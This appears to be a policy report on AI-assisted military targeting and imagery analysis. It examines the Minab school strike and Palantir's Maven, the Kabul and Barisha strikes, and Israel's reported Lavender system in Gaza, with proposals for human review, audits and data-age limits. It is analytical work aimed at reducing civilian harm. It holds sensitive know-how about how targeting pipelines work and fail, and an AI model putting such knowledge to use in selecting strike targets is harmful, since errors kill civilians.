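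Computer logs may hold the most useful evidence for judging the role of automation. They could show whether Maven proposed the site or a person entered it, who opened the record, whether that person viewed an image, and how long they spent on it. Investigators could compare Minab with other fixed targets from the same day. If staff routinely spent 20 seconds on each, the process itself was at fault, and other old entries probably got through too. Individual error would be a better explanation if staff normally checked recent imagery but missed this building.

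### What changed afterward

After the strike, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir says the aim is to find errors "that human review missed". The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorize strikes.

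These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. Software that compared the military label with public maps, business listings and recent images could have found a conflict in any of them, and an analyst could then have confirmed within minutes that the site was a school. The new check is semiautomated, because Maven cannot remove a target by itself. In imagery work, people usually check what software finds, but this check uses software to review human records. It can cover every target on a list, including those that no one suspects of being mislabeled.

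However, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If the software flags a building as a school and an analyst drops it from that day's list, the building keeps its old military label in the database until someone changes the record. Another command, or another program that reads the same database, could select the building again. The 2019 analyst's finding did not reach the database, and a flag from Maven might not either unless someone is responsible for entering it.

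The software also depends on evidence that a building's use has changed. The Minab school had a website, a playground and its own entrances. A clinic that recently opened in an old barracks might have none of these, and the software would find no inconsistency. An opponent could exploit the check by painting a playground beside a missile store, so analysts can't delete every target the software flags.

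Software also cannot give commanders more time. They reportedly went ahead with the Minab strike despite having warnings. If the new system flags 200 of 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, commanders will again have to choose between delaying strikes and overriding alerts. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether an unresolved flag blocks a strike, who may override it, or whether that person must record a reason.

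Staff may also rely on Maven more than before. Some reportedly expected it to catch stale intelligence when it had no such function, and now they have good reason to expect it. The military needs to know how often Maven catches it. It could collect several hundred former military buildings that are now schools, clinics or homes, enter them in a test list under their old labels, and count how many Maven flags. The list should include sites with little public information, because Maven is most likely to miss those.

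## Other incidents with and without automation

At Minab, an old record, a hurried target list and new software all contributed, so it is hard to tell what a careful human check would have prevented. Three other cases help separate these factors. In Kabul in 2021, people watched a car on video for hours and still attacked an innocent man. In the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, software reportedly detected a van that people had missed, and people then misjudged it. In Gaza, according to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, people approved targets from a machine-generated list in about 20 seconds each.

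### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard near Kabul airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. A suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops at the airport three days earlier, and commanders expected another attack.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the decision to strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly. They watched a compound they linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State with as many as six drones. When a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., they followed it until the missile struck at 4:53 p.m.

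McKenzie said his forces selected the car because of its movement at the compound. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that an algorithm matched the drone video to a car-bomb pattern, but says this is impossible to know. The public record describes people making the judgments.

Central Command's investigation of the Kabul drone strike shows what went wrong. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes in detail the 66 partly redacted pages of it that The New York Times obtained. The table combines Khan's account with the one in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

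| What the video showed | What the military concluded | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi collecting a bag | A match with how the airport bomber's group had operated | His employer's laptop |
| Men carefully loading containers into the trunk | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home |
| A car making many stops | A driver evading surveillance | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| A man in the courtyard | An accomplice | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
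| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Probably a propane tank |

Analysts correctly identified a car, containers and a man, but misinterpreted what they meant. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led a later review, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once analysts believed the car belonged to an attacker, they took every ordinary errand as further evidence. Eight hours of surveillance by six drones therefore provided much less checking than it seemed to, because everyone watching shared that belief. The belief had a weak basis, since the car was a Corolla, the most common car in Afghanistan.

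The original warning may still have been accurate. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 meters from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The analysts may have been looking for a real car and followed the wrong one.

#### The address and the courtyard

By McKenzie's timeline, the Corolla spent about three and a half of the eight hours at one address, which the military later learned was the office of Ahmadi's employer. That was plenty of time to look up the address, but apparently nobody did. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US military on civilian harm, argued in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that the address should have been available in the systems that record humanitarian sites. He thought targeting staff habitually consulted information about threats and neglected information about civilians.

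McKenzie said the attack was "not a rushed strike", while Said thought the schedule had made careful analysis difficult. Each description fits part of the day. Analysts had eight hours to study the car, but it entered the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., two minutes before the missile hit. The strike team reported two adult men there. According to CBS News, video from two minutes before the launch also showed a child, whom nobody noticed at the time. Said later told the Times that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. He considered the children easy to miss unless someone was looking for them, and no one had been assigned to do that.

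A CIA drone was also following the car, and its operators saw children moments before impact, but their warning did not reach the military in time. The strike team also failed to tell others that it was about to fire. Said thought that an announcement might have prompted people to offer information and delay the strike for a few minutes. As with the analyst who recognized the Minab school in 2019, the right information did not reach the people who needed it.

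Analysts did better when they reviewed the same footage frame by frame afterward, concluding within three hours that the strike had killed three children. They now had more time and were looking for civilians instead of trying to confirm a threat. Senior officials still defended the strike for more than two weeks and acknowledged the mistake only after the Times had published its own investigation.

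Said found no violation of law and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Vergun reports in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul* that Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand.

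#### Whether software could have helped

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the research organization CNA, concluded that AI might have helped avert the harm in Kabul. They proposed, among other measures, software that watches the area around a target and raises an alert when other people appear. Such software would not have needed to tell children from adults, because an alert that the courtyard held six people, when the team had reported two, would have been a good reason to wait.

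Software might not have helped. McKenzie described the people as "partially obscured forms" that were only briefly visible, and software also has difficulty with partly hidden objects. According to Lewis, the family had apparently been outside the camera's frame, which may have been true of some of the seven children. US forces in Afghanistan had already found a simpler remedy, having drone operators zoom out and look for civilians just before firing.

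Lewis and Ilachinski did not try a detector on the Kabul footage. The Pentagon could run one and record how many seconds of warning it would have given. It would also need to test the detector on video of many other courtyards, because operators would soon ignore an alert that went off whenever a family was at home.

An alert about bystanders might have saved the children, but it would not have cleared Ahmadi, and the team could still have killed him once he was alone. Software that compared each of his stops with a list of aid offices, schools and clinics would have addressed the basic error, and it would have had hours to do so. This records check, like the one Maven lacked at Minab, would need no image recognition beyond tracking the car. A program trained to find behavior typical of car bombers might have made matters worse by flagging the water containers and reinforcing what the analysts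 already believed.

### A van in Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the Barisha hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends when American aircraft fired on their van. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand. Airwars lists up to nine civilians reported killed in the whole operation, but only the attack on the van has been linked to Maven.

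That link became public in 2026. According to Shabibi, who relies on Katrina Manson's book about the program, most surveillance was directed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. This is a second-hand account of a classified operation. *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians* (Estrin, 2023) describes the military's redacted review of the incident without mentioning Maven.

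If Manson's account is right, the detection was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. People then had to decide whether it was a threat, and the military explained that decision by the van's movements. The van drove through a spot where combatants had just exchanged fire with US troops and continued toward other troops. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of it, and when the van did not stop, the military took this as "hostile intent".

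NPR used aerial photographs from the review to estimate how long the driver had to react. The van traveled only 50 to 70 feet between the warning and the strike, which would take two or three seconds at 15 miles an hour and half as long at 30. For those few seconds, a confused driver in the dark would look the same from the air as an attacker. A better detector could not have told them apart, although more time or a clearer signal might have made that possible. Waiting was also risky, because a van full of explosives could have reached the troops.

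The pilot then thought he saw explosions coming from the van, a possible sign of weapons, and fired a rocket at the men as they fled. The Pentagon could not later confirm what caused the explosions. The military made much the same inference from the fireball in Kabul two years later. The military had at first claimed that the van fired on its helicopters, but a Central Command document later acknowledged that this was untrue, according to Common Dreams.

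The Pentagon judged the claim of civilian deaths "not credible" and did not formally investigate it. It has no record of contacting Barakat. One of its documents recommended compiling any intelligence showing that the men were combatants, but the Pentagon has no record that anyone did. Meanwhile, NPR (2019) found that photographs of the shrapnel and the damaged van supported Barakat's account. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's later reporting but never released the results.

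Maven did not necessarily cause the deaths. Without the detection, the van might have driven past unharmed, or a soldier might have noticed it later and had even less time to decide. The case shows that a higher hit rate can be dangerous when people can't interpret the additional detections. Somebody must judge each vehicle that software finds near a raid, and often has only seconds to do so.

### Approving targets in Gaza

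In Gaza, the number of targets put human review under pressure. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems to propose targets. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel marked buildings, dozens in a day, and Lavender marked people. Fortune (2024) recounts that Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched, and that its list included as many as 37,000 people at one point.

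Lavender reportedly ranked people mainly from data other than imagery. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well software recognizes things in images, but it is relevant to what human approval means when a machine proposes targets faster than people can examine them.

The officers who spoke to +972 said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was male. One called the reviewers a "rubber stamp". According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the investigation, the reviewers did this despite knowing that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

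The 10 percent figure probably means that about one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, or 3,700 people out of 37,000. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 percent of Gaza's roughly two million people, the list would have been several times longer. Checking a target's sex would catch few of the errors on the list, because a man wrongly listed by the software would still pass. Although this check made the step semiautomated, it would have removed few more errors than a fully automated step.

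Another intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Feasibility depended on how thorough a review the army wanted and how many people it assigned. The table shows the work needed to go through a list of 37,000 names once.

| Time per name | Total work | Reviewers needed to finish in a week of eight-hour days |
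|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 55 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 330 |

A national army could probably spend five minutes on each name, though that might not be long enough to discover that someone had only a loose connection to a militant group. Spending half an hour on each would require hundreds of qualified people or a slower campaign.

The IDF denies that it worked this way. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and it says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an army can require an independent examination that some of its analysts skip. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defense institute, notes that outsiders can't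 fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

The IDF could show how meaningful the analysts' review was by publishing how often they rejected a name. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts rejected almost none, the review was a formality. A rejection rate near 10 percent would be more reassuring, provided that analysts rejected the right names.

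According to +972's sources, the army usually attacked people on the list at home at night, with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there. The 10 percent error rate excludes relatives who died beside a correctly identified militant, so even perfect identification would not have prevented those deaths. Preventing them would require a separate check of who was in the building, and a commander willing to call off the strike.

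### What incident reports leave out

Investigations of incidents are good at revealing how errors happen. A test of detectors would not have shown that analysts could take careful handling of a water container as a sign of explosives. With enough cases, researchers can also find recurring patterns. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that CNA analysts studied more than 2,000 instances of civilian harm and found that each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. Designers can use such a list to decide which mistakes a human or automated check should look for.

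These reports can't show how often analysts or software make mistakes. For that, researchers would also need to know how many times analysts watched a suspicious car and correctly left it alone, and nobody opens an inquiry into those cases. McKenzie made a related point when he said forces in Kabul had thwarted other attacks but conceded that "it's very difficult to prove the negative."

Incident reports leave out the mistakes that reviewers prevented, which can make human review look worse than it is. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 90 of the wrong ones. The military then carries out ten mistaken strikes, each approved by a person. Someone who read only the reports on those ten strikes would conclude that human review always fails, although it prevented 90 of the 100 mistakes. The Kabul strike shows that hours of human attention can fail to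 prevent a mistake, but not that leaving the decision to software would have led to fewer mistakes.

Other mistakes never become known, which makes both people and software look more accurate than they are. Journalists could reconstruct Ahmadi's day because Kabul had security cameras and experienced reporters, which remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia mostly lack. The military may also miss its own errors. Lewis points out that misidentification is hard to detect even after a strike, because the bias that led to the attack can also affect the assessment.

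The US-led coalition against Islamic State counted 34,706 strikes and at least 1,347 civilian deaths between August 2014 and October 2019, according to US Central Command. That is about four deaths per 100 strikes, but the count excludes deaths that the military considers "not credible". The totals also don't identify which strikes involved Maven, so, like the Somalia figures, they don't support firm conclusions.

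Much of the best evidence is classified, including Said's full report and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents that harmed civilians, even when the algorithms only supported a human decision. That would make it easier to learn how software contributes to mistakes. To compare error rates, the Pentagon would also have to count the strikes in which the same software was right and the wrong targets that reviewers rejected.

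## Which human steps should remain

Analysts and officers who work with imagery generally want software to find objects, but are less willing to let it explain what the objects mean. Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* reports the views of Susan Kalweit, speaking as NGA's director of analysis. She said her analysts welcomed machine help with "monitoring the mundane", such as detecting changes and identifying objects. She expected friction if a machine told them what an activity meant, because they value that work most and think they are best at it. They did want software to suggest alternative explanations that they could test.

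Kalweit estimated that analysts may spend half their time on familiar activities at familiar places, and less than 10 percent on unfamiliar activities at unfamiliar places. If software took over the familiar half and analysts moved a fifth of the time saved to the unfamiliar work, they would at least double the time they spend on it. Kalweit, a manager, did not say how she arrived at these estimates.

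Senior officers worry about different errors. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. He favors using AI to help select targets. Whitworth, while director of NGA, told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification were a "no-fail mission". The objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 percent of a satellite image, and he wanted several sources to agree before anyone called an identification certain. Having software search everything and people confirm the important results would address both concerns.

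There is little survey evidence on whether analysts trust the software. FedTech's *How AI Will Impact GEOINT Workforce* (2020) describes a survey of 150 people with a stake in geospatial intelligence, conducted by the publisher MeriTalk and an industry foundation. Of these, 77 percent expected human-machine teaming to be the norm within five years, but people can expect to use a tool without trusting it. Pierson judged in January 2026 that American organizations still relied mainly on manual analysis, which suggests the respondents were too optimistic, although "teaming" is vague enough that some may feel it has arrived.

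*Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) reports a survey that asked 108 intelligence professionals how strongly they supported the official US standards for analysis and how well they thought their organizations followed them. The professionals strongly supported every standard. The question about their organizations is closer to behavior, but the answers are still opinions, and neither question was about AI.

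No public study seems to have asked imagery analysts how much they trusted a detector and then recorded how they used it. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students favored the machine in questionnaires but relied on themselves in practice, so an agency shouldn't design a review process around what analysts say about their trust in a detector. It could compare their answers with its own records of how often they change the detector's boxes and, where the truth later becomes known, how often they were right.

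### Pierson's case for machine-first detection

Pierson wants software to make the first pass over imagery as standard practice. Analysts would focus on judgment, interpretation and managing the risk of escalation. They would scan images manually only when a case required it, and would have to justify doing so. She argues that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the Cold War system processed in a year, that software sorts it faster and more consistently than people, and that rivals already work this way.

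Pierson attributes analysts' resistance mostly to their agencies, which train them to check conclusions personally, reward them for individual judgment, and hold them responsible for reports that may lead to military action. Analysts may also wonder what their work is worth if machines examine all the imagery first. There is little doctrine on how to use a confidence score or account for a machine's errors, so checking by hand is the safe choice. She calls this "risk management embedded in tradecraft" and doesn't expect it to change until the doctrine does.

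Her account seems to conflict with Kalweit's description of analysts who welcome help with detection. Both could be right, because an analyst can welcome the detection boxes and still search the image again before signing the report.

Pierson uses China and Israel to show the disadvantages of waiting. In the South China Sea, China combines satellite images with coastal sensors and the radio signals that ships use to report their positions. Software learns the normal pattern of traffic and flags loitering ships, changes in formation and new construction. Pierson thinks China's advantage comes from watching continuously, even if it misclassifies some vessels. Israel has few analysts and faces constant threats, so it uses software to direct analysts to activity such as movement near known sites. She acknowledges that Israel's rapid adoption of this software has caused controversy over accountability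 and civilian harm.

These examples are better evidence that rivals have adopted automation than that automation gives them more accurate intelligence. Pierson relies on public reporting and gives no error rates for either country. Ships at sea are also relatively easy to track, especially when they broadcast their positions. If the officers who spoke to +972 were right, the human validation that Pierson wants to preserve had shrunk to about 20 seconds per name in Gaza.

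Pierson also compares imagery analysis to radiology, where she says the best systems let machines make the first pass and leave diagnosis to doctors. The Swedish mammography trial supports only part of this comparison, because a radiologist still read every scan. An agency has too few analysts to copy that arrangement for all its satellite imagery, but it could do so for a few important sites.

### What analysts learn by searching

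Arthur and colleagues made the opposing case six years earlier. They argued that analysts build a mental picture of a place by examining it repeatedly, and that they need this picture to judge what a new image means. They compared analysts to London taxi drivers, who have more gray matter in the hippocampus, a part of the brain used in navigation, than bus drivers do. Drivers who rely on a navigation app remember fewer routes.

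The analogy is plausible, but it is weak evidence about analysts because the brain studies did not include them. Arthur and colleagues also mention that the taxi drivers were worse at forming new visual and spatial memories. If analysts are similar, years spent searching one region could make it harder for them to learn another, which would be a problem because Kalweit wants them to spend more time on unfamiliar places.

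Pierson's case is strongest for detection, when the task is to find or count well-known objects. In the search for Chinese missile sites, novices with a detector did almost as well as trained students who searched for 60 hours. Arthur and colleagues' case is strongest for interpretation, when the meaning of an image depends on what is normal at that place.

But the two tasks are hard to separate completely, because people can only interpret what they have noticed. If no one trained the airfield detector to mark fuel trucks, an analyst who sees only the detected fighters can't conclude that they are preparing to fly. Pierson's exception for manual scanning may not help, since analysts can usually justify a search only where they already suspect something. A better rule would make machine detection the default for known objects and reserve a fixed share of analysts' time for searching whole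 images without having to justify it.

To find out how large that share should be, NGA could have one group of new analysts search whole images of certain sites for six months while another group reviewed a detector's boxes for the same sites. Both groups would then examine new images without boxes and explain what had changed and why it mattered. If the second group did just as well, NGA would have much less reason to keep routine searching.

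### US rules for analysis

The main US rules for intelligence analysis are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. ODNI has since amended the directive, most notably to require annual training. The latest approval dates to June 2023, according to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

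Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including their age and the possibility of deception. They should also explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say when a judgment has changed. These duties make up much of what an agency loses when it removes a human step.

The rules clearly apply to a report that an analyst writes with a detector's help. They may not apply to an aircraft count that software sends straight to a database, because the directive covers "analytic products" and an agency could classify the count as data. An analyst who later cited the count would still have to describe its quality, and could do so properly only if the database recorded that nobody had checked it.

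The directive also defines words for probability. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent. Software that wrote its own reports might translate a detector score of 99 percent as "almost certain". In the 2017 missile-site search, fewer than one in a hundred places with such scores contained a site, which is slightly below even the range for "almost no chance". An agency has to correct the scores for local conditions before it lets software choose the words.

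For a time, federal rules also covered fully automated reports. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. It classed using AI alone to produce finished intelligence as "high-impact", so agencies had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance and keep monitoring the results. Officials could waive these safeguards for up to a year and then renew the waiver.

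On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind these rules and its "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), still calls for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing, and orders officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days. Unless that policy contains a similar rule, NGA may now be free to choose whether to use its "machine-generated" label.

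The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also favors faster adoption. According to Pierson, it puts single accountable leaders in charge of major projects, with aggressive timelines and measurable outcomes. Judging these leaders on speed gives them a reason to remove any check that causes delay. Also judging them on false identifications would give them a reason to keep the checks that prevent those errors.

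Written rules don't guarantee compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, in which officials said AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects the GAO surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage systems.

### Whether the weapons directive covers imagery

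The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It is meant to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

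The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It applies to a detector on an armed drone that selects what the drone attacks. It does not clearly apply to the detection if the same detector adds a vehicle to a target database and a pilot attacks that vehicle the next day, although a mistake by the detector could kill the same people.

Official assurances about human control have the same gap. On March 11, 2026, less than two weeks after the Minab strike, Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A commander could keep that promise and still approve a strike on a school because it was recorded as a naval building.

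Some members of Congress want to extend the rules to earlier steps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill that would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine this would be a "big change". Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

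The CSIS proposal would close the gap, but it could require the same review for a routine aircraft count as for an armed drone. The House wording is more practical because it depends on how people use the output. Someone would still have to decide when a count made for general monitoring begins to influence an attack.

Earlier steps in targeting have their own rules. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that careless target development can harm US strategy. The Pentagon may also have changed its broader targeting doctrine. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, the technology company SoftwareSeni's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished doctrine, approved in April 2026, under which commanders would supervise AI-initiated strikes and could veto them,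 instead of approving each one in advance. If this secondhand account is accurate, people would have even less chance to catch an imagery error at the end of the process.

International law is broader than the weapons directive because it applies to the attack, whatever tools people use to prepare it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that the duty to take all feasible steps to verify a target applies to the entire targeting process. Commanders would therefore have to assess the AI's reliability as well as the target. The United States has not ratified the treaty she discusses, but she regards this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Her argument gives commanders good reason to ask whether anyone checked an image, but under the law they decide how much checking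 is feasible.

### Moving human effort to where it helps

An agency can remove people from routine detection and use some of the time this saves for safeguards at other steps. Few researchers have tested such safeguards with imagery analysts, so the evidence for most of them comes from other fields or from simple arithmetic.

#### Routing by confidence and consequence

Because confidence scores can be badly wrong in a new place, an agency should also consider what will happen if a result is wrong. A simple scheme might look like this:

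| Use of the result | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to point a satellite | Release unchecked | Release unchecked or ignore |
| Warn of unusual activity | Release with a label, then check | Check first |
| Add an object to a target list | Check first, using a second source | Check first, using a second source |

Having analysts check every detection that is a candidate for a target list restores human error correction where mistakes would do the most harm, and makes someone answerable for the result. Suppose software produces 10,000 detections a day, and 200 of them are candidates. At ten minutes each, checking those 200 would take about four analysts a full working day, while checking all 10,000 would take more than 200 analysts.

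The Swedish trial is the best evidence for routing, although it supports using software only to decide which images get a second look.

Routing also fails if people reuse an unchecked result for a more serious purpose. For example, a count made to decide where to point a satellite could end up in a target file a year later. The database should block the use of such a count for targeting until someone has checked it.

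#### Auditing what the software discards

Audits restore some of the human searching that automation removes, but purely random audits are inefficient when objects are rare. In the launcher example, roughly 99,000 tiles were discarded. Examining a random 3,000 of them would take analysts more than eight hours. If they found no launchers, they could be 95 percent sure only that the detector had missed fewer than about 100. To rule out ten or more missed launchers with the same confidence, they would have to examine about 25,600 tiles and find none, which would take 71 hours.

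Checking the tiles that the detector nearly flagged is much more efficient than checking random tiles. In the same example, lowering the threshold would have flagged about 5,000 more tiles, containing four of the five missed launchers. Analysts could look through those tiles in 14 hours. The same number of random tiles would contain, on average, a quarter of one launcher.

It is still useful for analysts to review a small random sample of the discarded images, because a detector may give a very low score to a new type of launcher. The agency also has to keep the discarded images. If satellites filter images in orbit, as Pierson proposes, they would need to send down a random share of the images they would otherwise delete, which uses some of the bandwidth that filtering was supposed to save.

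Directive 203 already requires agencies to review a selection of their analytic products. That program could include machine-generated reports, but auditors would need a separate sample to find objects that never led to a report.

#### Limits on the age of source data

An age limit makes someone question an old record before using it. The age should be counted from the date a person last confirmed what the site was for. A record can look current because a clerk corrected its coordinates yesterday, even if nobody has looked at the building in ten years. The limit should also depend on the target, since a mobile launcher may move within an hour and a bridge probably won't move.

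Spreading the checks over the year would make them manageable. To check each of 20,000 fixed sites once a year, an agency's analysts would have to check about 55 a day. At half an hour per site, that would take three or four analysts each day. The agency might also need new satellite images, which would compete with other requests.

Alerts alone may not be enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed them before the Minab strike. Gbele, citing The New York Times, notes that officers were also expected to check NGA's data when a target record was out of date. Software that blocks expired records would be harder to ignore, although commanders would still need a way to override it in an emergency. No published trial shows how often they would override it.

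#### Independent second looks

A second analyst can catch a colleague's mistake and argue for a different conclusion, but only if they haven't adopted the first analyst's belief, as happened among those watching the car in Kabul. The second analyst should see the image before the machine's label or the first analyst's answer. At Minab, "What is this building used for?" would have been a better question than "Is this still part of the naval base?"

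A second review can be quick when the first reviewer has already removed most of the false alarms. In the launcher example, a second reviewer needed to examine only 93 tiles to double the precision, if the two reviewers' errors were independent. The agency could mix in 93 tiles that the first reviewer had rejected, so that the second reviewer couldn't guess the earlier verdict. The second review would then take about half an hour.

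A different kind of sensor can provide a more independent check than another person looking at the same picture. So Whitworth's preference for overlapping sources makes sense, as long as the sources don't all depend on a single old database entry.

#### Recorded reasons for overrides

When people have to record why they overrode a machine or a warning, investigators can later learn who made the decision and what they knew. The record also protects an analyst who disagreed with a conclusion and turned out to be right.

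Requiring an explanation for every rejected box would be a mistake. The launcher reviewer rejects about 950 false alarms, and spending 30 seconds explaining each would add almost eight hours to a three-hour review. Tired reviewers would soon learn that pressing "accept" was easier. An agency should ask for reasons only for overrides with serious consequences and for a random share of acceptances, so that agreeing with the machine is not always less work.

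There is little evidence that writing down reasons improves decisions, and Bainbridge's doubts about logbooks suggest it may not. The main benefit may come afterward, when managers can look for patterns, such as a commander who overrides every age warning or a reviewer who hasn't rejected anything in a month.

#### Practice without the detector

To preserve analysts' skill at searching, an agency could set aside one working day in ten for examining images without software-drawn boxes. In a team of 50, this would take the time of five analysts. Archived images with known contents would be best for some of this work, because analysts could find out what they had missed.

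The case for this safeguard rests mainly on Bainbridge's theory and Arthur and colleagues' study of taxi drivers. No published trial has shown how much practice imagery analysts need, or whether one day in ten would be enough. But the practice sessions would produce useful data even if they did little for analysts' skills. The agency could run the detector on the same images to find out which objects its analysts still recognize better than the software does, and change the routing rules accordingly.
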